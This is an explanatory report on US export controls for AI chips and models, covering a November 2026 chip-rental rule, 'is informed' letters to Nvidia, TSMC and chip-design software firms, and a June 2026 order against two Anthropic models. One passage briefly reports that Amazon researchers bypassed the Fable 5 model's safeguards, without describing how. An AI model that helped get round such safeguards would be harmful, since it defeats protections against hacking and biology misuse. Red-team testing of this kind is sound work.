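According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090 and the related ".z" items, along with associated software and technology. It excludes 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that manufacturers place next to AI processors. Because the rule includes software, an operator may still need a license after the last server arrives.

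The restriction applies only if the exporter, reexporter or transferor has "knowledge" of the end use at the time of the transaction. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability of that end use, which BIS can infer if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. If a Malaysian operator tells its server supplier that a Beijing company has reserved 5,000 chips, the supplier has knowledge. The supplier would also be at risk if the operator's only announced customer was a new Singapore company with no visible business and the supplier chose not to ask who owned it.

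The control applies whether the data center provides the computing power directly or indirectly. An operator therefore can't avoid it by renting 1,000 H100s to a local reseller that it knows will pass the access on to a Chinese developer. The control also covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted customer, as Morrison Foerster put it. This probably includes a contractor in Thailand that trains a model for a Chinese company and delivers only the weights.

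An operator must add up the computing power it provides across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Batam, and runs the two sites as one system, the total is 800. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

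Another reason to separate them is that the control, read literally, applies to any chips destined for a data center over the threshold, regardless of who will use the chips. An operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company and then orders 200 more for the same data center to serve a Malaysian hospital may need a license for the hospital's chips too.

The rule is less clear on whether an operator has to add up the computing power it rents to different restricted customers. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 400 H100s, would be below the threshold if they are counted separately and above it if they are counted together. Counting them together would be safer, since the threshold describes the data center's provision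 of computing power.

If new customers take a data center over the threshold after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs the license. The original supplier is not responsible for a change it did not know about when it shipped the chips.

The see-through provision removes the de minimis exemption for US-origin chips if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

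The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online retailers use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose what appears in a feed. BIS excluded them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance, which runs TikTok's recommendations and also develops large language models. It will probably be hard to apply, because the same chips can do both kinds of work. An operator that relies on it needs a way to know that a customer is ranking videos and not training a general-purpose model, and many customers will not want the operator to inspect what they run.

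BIS reviews license applications for rentals case by case, so renting chips is still less restricted than buying them, though the gap has narrowed. For example, if a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia wants to buy 800 H100s, its supplier faces a presumption of denial. If it wants to rent 800, the operator's application gets case-by-case review. If it wants to rent 700, § 744.24 does not require a license.

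The rule also appears to leave out data centers inside the United States. It refers to data centers "wherever located", but § 744.24 requires a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and under the EAR an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. A chip installed in Virginia has undergone none of these. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have covered some rentals of computing power in US data centers.

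### When the rule applies

BIS announced the rule in a press release dated November 15, 2026, and the rule went on public display the next day. It took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

Under § 744.24(b)(3), a data center that was providing this much computing power to restricted customers before publication must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, to continue doing so "or face future export restrictions". An operator that first went over the threshold on December 1, 2026 needed a license before it did so. Some press reports mistake the 90-day period for a delay in the start of the whole rule.

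The operator has to obtain the license within the 90 days, not just apply for it, and this could be difficult. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that BIS was taking longer on average to process license applications, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown. An operator could file a complete application in December and still have no answer in February. It would then have to choose between reducing the rental and continuing without a license at the risk of enforcement by BIS.

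Another error is in the summary above Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, which describes restrictions on chip sales to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations". The new control depends on where the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent, so the data center can be in Malaysia, Brazil or Germany. Advanced chips going to a data center in China already needed a license, so a rule limited to such sites would have added little.

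### A worked example

Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator has 2,000 H100s in Johor and no other site. It rents 700 of them to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. Each chip has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400

This is below 12,000,000, so § 744.24 does not require a license. The operator's other 1,300 chips do not count because it rents them to customers without a restricted parent. A few months later the Singapore company asks for another 100:

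800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600

The operator now needs a license before it provides the extra chips, even though it has bought nothing and no hardware has moved. Without a license, it can provide at most 757 H100s, or 94 servers if it rents out only whole eight-chip servers.

Newer hardware gives a very different result. Nvidia's GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 by the Institute for Progress's figures, so 200 chips total exactly 12,000,000. Wiley notes that the threshold is "greater than" that number, so the 201st chip triggers the requirement. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, so an operator could rent out two full racks without triggering it, but not three.

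| Chips rented to the Singapore company | Aggregate TPP with H100s | License under § 744.24? | Aggregate TPP with GB300s | License under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,166,400 | No | 12,000,000 | No |
| 700 | 11,082,400 | No | 42,000,000 | Yes |
| 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes | 48,000,000 | Yes |

TPP counts the GB300's 4-bit speed, so the threshold is stricter for that chip than its advantage in useful speed over the H100 would justify. On 8-bit work, 200 GB300s perform about 1.0 million trillion operations per second, and 757 H100s perform about 1.5 million trillion. A customer that trains models at 8 bits can therefore get about 50% more computing power below the threshold by renting H100s.

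The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, 757 H100s would take about five months to train V3. That figure excludes failed experiments and other preparatory work, and leading models now take far more computing power than V3 did. The threshold seems low enough to obstruct the training of a leading model at any one site, but it still allows research, training smaller models and answering a fair number of user queries. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in the Indosat case would be more than seven times the threshold if each has a TPP of about 40,000.

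TPP measures speed, not total computation. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year gets far more computation than one that rents 800 for a week, yet only the second rental is over the threshold. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast links among all the chips, but it would work well for answering queries or running many separate experiments. BIS could treat the arrangement as evasion if the operators were coordinating, but it would have a harder time objecting if each had found the customer independently.

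### Does the rule regulate the service or the chips?

Section 744.24 formally regulates the chips. The license covers their export, reexport or in-country transfer, and the rental matters because it is the end use. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not "entirely upend" it. A rental below the threshold is still a service outside the EAR, as is a rental of chips that are not themselves subject to the EAR.

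The distinction matters little in practice for an operator that is still buying chips, because its supplier will ask about its customers and may refuse to ship without a license. Operators that already have all the chips they need are a harder case, and their position depends on when the rental began.

If such an operator goes over the threshold after November 19, 2026, BIS treats the new rental as a change of end use and therefore as an in-country transfer. BIS now counts providing large amounts of computing power to restricted customers as a separate end use, even if the operator already ran a cloud business and still possesses every chip. Without this definition, BIS could control the delivery of chips to a data center but not a later decision to rent them to someone else.

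Even this argument is difficult to apply to an operator that was already over the threshold before publication, because its chips have the same use as before and it is hard to identify a new transfer for BIS to license. This may explain the unusual wording of the 90-day provision, under which an operator that continues without a license faces "future export restrictions" rather than the penalty one might expect for a violation. The provision looks more like a threat to cut off supplies than an ordinary license requirement, although BIS might argue that it is both.

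Ignoring such a threat would be risky even for an operator that does not plan to expand. Elsewhere in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons involved in evasion. Either could affect replacement parts and software as well as new chips. Most data centers also replace their processors after some years, so an operator that needs no chips in 2027 may need thousands in 2030. The threat would be weakest against a company that expects to buy its next generation of hardware from China.

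The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer legal authority by covering remote access itself. BIS could then require a license for an existing rental without identifying a transfer, and it could probably extend that requirement to data centers inside the United States. The House's support for the bill may suggest that BIS lacked this power. Supporters of the November rule can reply that Congress may clarify a power an agency already has, and that BIS has long regulated what people do with exported goods.

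### The dispute over earlier deployments

In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "a series of significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that were serving Chinese customers before the rule existed. The central issue is whether some of the chips already needed a license when suppliers delivered them.

The older wording gives BIS some support. Section 744.23, in the version BIS quoted, required a license for certain chips destined "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The word "for" could cover more than delivery to that entity. If a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips only because a Chinese developer has agreed to rent all of them for their working life, the chips are arguably for the developer. The November rule's introduction also uses "for" when describing existing law, and calls the new control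 a "logical extension" of that law.

There are several reasons to doubt this reading. The example in § 744.23 is a Chinese cloud provider, which receives the chips and runs the data center, not a customer that sends jobs to someone else's data center. BIS told companies in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity. Wiley accordingly writes that US export controls did not bar these rentals before the November rule. BIS's conduct also suggests a gap, since it asked the public in 2023 how to address rented infrastructure and tied its May 2025 warning to weapons and military intelligence. The November rule also states that it "establishes new restrictions".

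The objection seems strong for an ordinary cloud company with many customers, some of them Chinese. It is weaker if a Chinese company chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and had exclusive use of it, because the local owner may then have been little more than a nominal buyer. BIS's opinions on cloud services would also be no defense for a supplier that had lied about the recipient.

General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) bars a company from using, servicing, financing or reselling an item subject to the EAR if the company knows that an export violation has occurred in connection with the item. If the original delivery of chips was unlawful, an operator that learns of this could break the law by continuing to run them, and a repair company that learns of it could do so by fixing them.

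BIS's May 2026 guidance gives limited protection. It lets "bona fide operators" continue to use and service their chips, but only if they are "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR", a condition quoted by Holland & Knight. An operator whose past rentals are in dispute cannot be sure it meets this condition. Baker McKenzie see "some comfort" in the guidance but put a question mark after "Safe Harbor".

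The 90-day provision makes the problem more urgent. To get a license, an operator has to tell BIS which restricted customers it serves and how much computing power they use. If BIS believes the chips needed a license in the first place, the application could help it build a case against the operator or its supplier. BIS generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty.

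## Export orders sent to a single company

The November 2026 rule applies to every company whose transactions fall within its terms. BIS can also write to a single company and require a license for sales that did not need one the day before. A binding instruction of this kind, addressed to a named company, is an export order. The most common type is the "is informed" letter, named after the regulations, under which a license requirement can begin when BIS "informs" a company of it. In guidance for industry, BIS (2024) described the letters as notices of extra license requirements for specific items going to specific recipients or destinations, or for specific activities of US persons.

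A company that receives a letter can still apply for a license, so the letter is not formally a ban. It has the effect of a ban if BIS refuses the applications or leaves them unanswered. BIS is likely to refuse them when it bases the letter on military use in China, because it normally reviews those applications with a presumption of denial.

### Legal basis and signature

ECRA directs the Secretary of Commerce to maintain a process for telling people individually that they need a license to export. BIS does this through Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the end-use controls. At least ten sections of Part 744 let BIS inform a company of a license requirement. Each covers a particular use, such as nuclear weapons, missiles or military intelligence, and BIS generally has to find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be put to that use. BIS doesn't have to show that the company broke a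 rule, and the item need not be on the control list.

For chips, the best-known of these sections is § 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, which concerns military uses and users in seven countries, including China and Russia. It lets BIS require a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country) of any item". BIS evidently reads "specific" to include a whole class of transactions, because it has used letters to individual companies to cover every sale of a product to China.

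Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give notice under § 744.21. The official may do so orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. By contrast, the March 2024 BIS text of § 744.22, which covers military intelligence, names no official who must give the notice. Commerce relied partly on that section in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

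### Contents and effective date

According to BIS's 2024 guidance, each letter specifies the items or activities that need a license, the policy BIS will use to review applications, and how to apply. The guidance does not list evidence or a detailed explanation among the letter's contents.

The requirement applies as soon as the company has notice. Under BIS's general instructions for Part 744, a company whose goods are already on their way "may not proceed any further" without a license. A published rule, by contrast, often gives such shipments a grace period. Violating a letter carries the same penalties as violating any other license requirement. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or $300,000 before adjustment for inflation, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

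BIS also sends "red flag" letters, which are warnings rather than orders. A red flag letter tells a supplier that one of its customers may have illegally resold the same type of goods. The supplier must then resolve the concern, decline the sale or apply for a license. If BIS later brings a case, it treats ignoring the warning as an aggravating factor. A data center operator whose supplier stops deliveries because of a BIS letter should ask which kind it was, since after a red flag letter the supplier may be able to resume once the operator answers some questions.

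### Why the letters are usually confidential

BIS does not publish "is informed" letters, which can reveal who a company's customers are, what it plans to sell them, or what US intelligence agencies know about a buyer. ECRA also limits what the government may release about license applications and related information.

These limits apply to the government, and the EAR do not generally forbid a company to disclose a letter it receives. A publicly traded company may have to tell investors if the letter puts a significant part of its sales at risk. Much of the public record therefore comes from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nvidia disclosed its August 2022 letter after five days and its April 2025 letter after six. A private company can choose whether to disclose, and Anthropic announced its order within hours.

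Foreign customers have no right to a copy of a letter sent to their supplier. A data center operator in Johor might learn of the letter from the supplier's SEC filing, from the press, or when a delivery fails to arrive.

### How a letter differs from other orders

The following table compares the main ways in which BIS can stop a supplier from dealing with a foreign data center.

| Measure | Who must comply | When it takes effect | Position of a foreign operator |
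|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Everyone whose transactions meet its terms | On the date BIS sets, sometimes the day of publication | Must follow it for its own resales, moves and changes of use |
| "Is informed" letter | The company that receives it | On notice | Not bound unless BIS writes to it too, but may lose its supplier |
| Suspended or revoked license | The license holder and others relying on the license | When BIS notifies the holder, with no advance warning required | Can no longer receive shipments under that license |
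| Entity List designation | Anyone supplying the listed party with the items specified | Usually on publication | If listed, needs licensed suppliers; if a customer is listed, may need a license to supply it |
| Temporary denial order | The named party and anyone dealing with it in items subject to the EAR | When BIS issues it, at first for up to 180 days | Must not supply such items to the named party or help it obtain them |

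A foreign operator that has not received a letter can still break the law by helping its supplier ignore one. ECRA bans dealing in an item connected with a known violation, including one that is about to occur, according to the text on GovInfo. If the operator knows that its supplier needs a license and arranges delivery without one, both can be in violation. BIS can also address a letter to a foreign company directly, as it did with TSMC.

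Revoking one company's authorization can affect many others. When BIS removed the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix from the validated end-user program at the end of 2025, every supplier that had shipped under that status needed a new basis for its exports. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79*, a notice to exporters, explains that each plant would obtain its own license from BIS and give the license number to its suppliers.

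When BIS adds a company to the Entity List, the restriction applies to all of that company's suppliers, whereas a letter binds only the suppliers that receive one. In September 2020, BIS sent a letter telling the US equipment maker Applied Materials that it needed a license to sell certain items to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to Kharon. BIS extended the restriction to suppliers worldwide in December 2020 by adding SMIC to the Entity List. Applied Materials later shipped equipment to SMIC through South Korea without the required license and agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, according to Mondaq (2026).

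Adding a company to the Entity List also involves more of the government than sending it a letter. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. BIS set out broader criteria for listing in the Federal Register (2008), which required "specific and articulable facts", and said it would not use those criteria to list US persons. A letter doesn't require a committee decision or a public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not require formal approval from the other departments that review license applications, S&P Global (2026) reported. At that time BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

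A temporary denial order is an enforcement measure that BIS uses when it believes it must act to prevent an imminent violation. BIS can issue the order without first hearing from the company, and makes it public so that other companies know not to deal with the named party.

### The first Nvidia letters

BIS rarely used "is informed" letters before 2022, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). On August 26 of that year, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China (including Hong Kong) and Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes the company's SEC filing on the requirement, which also covered systems containing these chips. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reports that the requirement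 also applied to any later Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips.

The government's stated reason was the risk of military use. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales to China that quarter, and its competitor AMD reported restrictions too, according to Fortune (2022).

The letter also interfered with Nvidia's own operations, because some work on the H100 depended on exports to China. One day after Nvidia disclosed the letter, it announced that the government had authorized the transfers needed to continue developing the chip. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022), Nvidia was also allowed to make the exports needed to support US customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023, and to fill A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September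 1, 2023.

Six weeks after the letter, BIS published its first general controls on advanced chips, which applied to every supplier. By autumn 2023, a trade lawyer quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2023) was seeing "more and more" use of letters to control new technology before formal rules were in place.

Nvidia disclosed two more notices in 2023. In August it told investors that it now needed licenses to send some A100 and H100 products to certain customers outside China, including some in the Middle East. Data center companies there faced a US restriction that did not appear in any published rule until October. On October 23, the government told Nvidia that the new rule's license requirement for its data center chips applied immediately, while other companies had until mid-November.

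### The letter to TSMC

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC was not supposed to make such chips for it. An intermediary appeared to have ordered the chip.

Reuters reported in November that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter requiring it, from November 11, to stop shipping Chinese customers AI chips made with 7-nanometer or more advanced processes. The letter could bind TSMC, a Taiwanese company, because of the foreign direct product rule.

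The company did not publish the letter or say how much it cost the business. Two months later, BIS issued its general due diligence rule for chip factories. As in 2022, BIS had used a letter to stop shipments while it prepared a rule.

### The H20 letter

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, and its performance was just below the published limits. It performs 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits:

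296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP

The H20's TPP is about half the main threshold in entry 3A090. The chip measures 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 2.9. The entry's lower limits would have covered it at a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. However, its fast memory, which TPP doesn't measure, makes it good at answering queries with a trained model.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, so BIS was holding Nvidia to a stricter technical test than its published one.

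Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia said it had also been unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. AMD received a similar restriction on its MI308 chip and estimated charges of up to $800 million.

The stated reason was the risk that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. This matches § 744.23, which allows BIS to require a license for exports "to a certain end-user" because of that risk. A requirement covering every buyer in China is hard to reconcile with that phrase, but Nvidia did not contest the requirement in court.

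BIS kept the requirement but began granting licenses in August 2025. The administration said it expected 15% of the revenue in return. Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation to put this into effect. It is hard to see how BIS could have written one, because ECRA forbids charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The licenses did little to increase sales, because the Chinese authorities were by then discouraging companies from buying the chip.

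### The letters to chip-design software companies

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and check a chip's circuits. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate the market. In late May 2025 BIS told them they needed a license to supply such software and related technology to parties in China or to Chinese military end users anywhere.

Cadence received its letter on May 23 and Synopsys received one on May 29. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year, and Reuters reported that the company told its staff in China to stop sales and services. On July 2 BIS told the companies that it had rescinded the restrictions with immediate effect.

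The interruption lasted about 40 days, but its effects lasted longer, at least for Synopsys. In September, the company blamed disappointing results partly on the restrictions, which it said had led Chinese customers to start fewer chip designs. A customer that begins a two-year design project has to consider whether its supplier will still be able to support the software when the project ends.

BIS had sent similar letters about ethane, a petrochemical raw material, and withdrew them on the same day as the others. The US exporter Enterprise Products had disclosed that BIS cited a risk of military use in China. Both withdrawals followed a trade agreement in which China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths. The timing suggests that the letters were mainly meant to pressure China, though BIS may have had real concerns about military use.

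The June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the best-documented one since then. Others may exist, because neither BIS nor a private recipient has to announce them.

### The case for individual letters

The best argument for using letters is speed, which leaves buyers little time to stockpile chips. BIS can issue rules quickly under ECRA, but it still has to draft them and deal with companies it may know little about. The October 2023 letter to Nvidia, for example, closed a period of several weeks in which the company could still have shipped the newly restricted chips.

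Sending orders to specific companies can work well when only a few make a product. Three letters covered most of the world's advanced EDA software, so BIS didn't have to write a definition that might also have covered unrelated engineering programs. Letters work less well for chips already on the market. A letter to Nvidia does not restrict an independent distributor in Singapore that has H100s in stock, so BIS needs a rule or more letters to stop the distributor from selling them.

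Secrecy is useful when BIS suspects a particular buyer and does not want to reveal how much it knows. It seems much less useful for a countrywide restriction on a leading product, because customers find out when they try to order and a publicly traded supplier may have to disclose the letter within days.

### The case against them

A company that receives a letter cannot point out mistakes before the letter takes effect. Nvidia, for example, needed authorizations in September 2022 because its letter threatened the development of an American chip. A short consultation would probably have revealed this problem, and the government could have included the authorizations in the original requirement.

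The lack of public reasons also makes it hard for other companies to know what is expected of them. After the letter to Anthropic, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Commerce what criteria it had applied, whether other models had similar capabilities, and whether it had sent equivalent letters to other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A BIS rule with a technical threshold would have made these questions largely unnecessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the order a "standardless export letter" and urges Congress to create a licensing process with defined standards.

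A letter can also favor one company over another, since a supplier that BIS leaves unrestricted can take business from a competitor that it restricts. This may be justified if only one company's product poses the risk, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the evidence. A company under investigation, or in a political dispute with the administration, has more reason to worry. At the July 2026 hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement when it could be examining BIS's policies. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

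The strength of these objections depends on what BIS does after it sends the letter. BIS followed its 2022 letter to Nvidia and its letter to TSMC with published rules within about two months, so competitors soon faced the same restrictions and could read them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that letters often precede public restrictions. The EDA letters led to no rule, and BIS withdrew them as part of a bargain over rare earths. One can defend that bargain on the grounds that rare earths matter to national security too, but it gives companies reason to doubt the next letter that cites military use.

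Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publicly list models of concern under 0Y521, a temporary control-list category for items it has not yet classified. That would take more work than a letter, since BIS would have to describe the item well enough for every developer to tell whether its own product qualified.

### How far ECRA limits court review

Someone who objects to a federal agency's decision can ordinarily sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and a court can set the decision aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, ignored important evidence or skipped a required procedure. But Congress exempted most functions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, in the U.S. Code section titled *Administrative procedure*.

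Because of this exemption, a company that receives an "is informed" letter cannot bring the claim that the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi brought against the Defense Department, even if BIS's evidence is equally weak. In January 2021, the department designated Xiaomi as a Communist Chinese military company under a law with no such exemption. Two months later, a federal judge blocked the designation because the department had not supported it with substantial evidence.

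The company can argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers Congress gave it. Courts can hear this claim without the APA, but it rarely succeeds. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. The company generally has to show that BIS violated a clear and specific limit in the statute, not just that BIS's interpretation is debatable.

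Two companies lost export-control cases against the Commerce Department in the federal appeals court in Washington in July 2022. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to put it on the Entity List over human rights. The court refused to suspend the listing because the statute did not clearly rule out that ground. FedEx objected to being held liable for carrying packages when it did not know they violated export controls. The court found that BIS had the authority to interpret the law that way.

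A challenge to a letter would be stronger if it could cite an explicit prohibition, and ECRA contains at least one that may be relevant. Under § 4813(b), BIS generally cannot use the act to control items that the president could not restrict under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which protects many "informational materials", such as publications and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack, but § 4813(b) applies it to ECRA unless the president makes a specific determination. Chips are plainly not informational materials. Software and the output of AI models might be, although IEEPA's protection excludes some export-controlled items.

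Commerce may face another limit when it relies on § 4817 of ECRA, which concerns emerging technologies. That section allows temporary controls through individual letters, but the process for identifying the technologies must "include a notice and comment period", according to the text on GovInfo. If Commerce skipped that step, a challenger would have a more concrete argument than general unfairness. The government could answer that temporary controls are meant for cases that cannot wait.

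A company might also bring constitutional claims, which courts treat as barred only when Congress has clearly said so. It could argue that the government denied it due process, restricted its speech or punished it for its opinions. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on a retaliation claim against the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The case did not involve ECRA, and in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law.

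The company can also challenge a letter within the Commerce Department by applying for a license and appealing a refusal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, though an appeal does not normally suspend the license requirement. It could instead ignore the letter and defend itself when BIS tries to impose a penalty. BIS's published procedures would then require BIS to issue a charging letter with the "essential facts" of the alleged violation, and would entitle the company to a hearing. Few companies would take that risk, since they could face criminal charges or lose their export privileges if they were wrong.

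Customers have an even harder time challenging an order in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used one of Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23, 2026, arguing that the order went beyond what ECRA and other laws allow. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company based its claim on a contractual right to use the model. A customer has to show that the order caused its loss, even though the letter was addressed to someone else and the supplier decided how to comply. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, on June 30. The withdrawal gave the government an argument that the court had nothing left to decide.

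A foreign data center operator would face the same difficulties and might also struggle to claim constitutional rights, because it is a foreign company acting abroad. Its contract with the supplier may be more useful than a lawsuit against BIS, particularly if the contract entitles it to a refund when an export order prevents delivery.

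## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

Because of the Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026, every customer of two AI models, American or foreign, lost access to at least one of them for a little over 18 days. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had released both three days earlier.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the two models' predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, about 200 of them according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the organizations, members of a program called Project Glasswing, were to use it to repair their own systems. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to organizations that already had the preview. Axios' *Anthropic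 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, and that Anthropic would lift some of these for Mythos 5.

### From release to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times that it was about to release Fable 5 and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release (Freifeld, 2026).

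On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The main events of June 12 were as follows, in Eastern time:

- 1:00 pm: Officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, according to Axios' source at the company.
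- 5:21 pm: Anthropic received the letter.
- 8:50 pm: Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended access, which IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces.
- 9:26 pm: AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).
- About 10:00 pm: Users had lost Fable 5.

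Spencer Fane treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. According to Axios, the deadline came from the phone call and had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would need an individual license "until further notice" for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports (releases to foreign persons inside the United States). Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

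Bloomberg and Reuters, which both saw the letter, differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why they were necessary. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both reports can be true if Lutnick stated the legal ground but not the facts behind it. Harvard Law Review also found no explanation in the letter of how the models would help military intelligence.

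### Why a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The provider of a hosted model typically knows a user's email address, payment details and internet address. The internet address gives a rough location, so a provider can block a whole country. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China. None of this establishes citizenship. The order covered a French engineer in Chicago on a temporary work visa but not an American colleague, and the two would look alike to Anthropic. Blocking every foreign internet address would have left the engineer connected and cut off Americans traveling abroad.

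Business customers made the problem harder. Many of them connect their own programs to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so a request reaches Anthropic under the customer's account, regardless of who typed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign employees or contractors might use a model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Anthropic would have needed each of these customers to check its users and block some of them, which it could not have arranged in one evening.

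In theory, Anthropic could lawfully have applied for licenses instead, or readmitted customers one at a time as they proved that they had only American users. Either would have taken much longer, and few large companies could have proved this. The technical explanation for the shutdown seems sufficient. When Commerce eased the order two weeks later, it approved whole organizations together with their foreign employees, which removed the need to check anyone's nationality. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since it affected Americans even though the rule was about foreigners.

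Whether answering a foreigner's query is an export at all is a separate legal question, and Anthropic complied without waiting for an answer.

### What each side says caused the order

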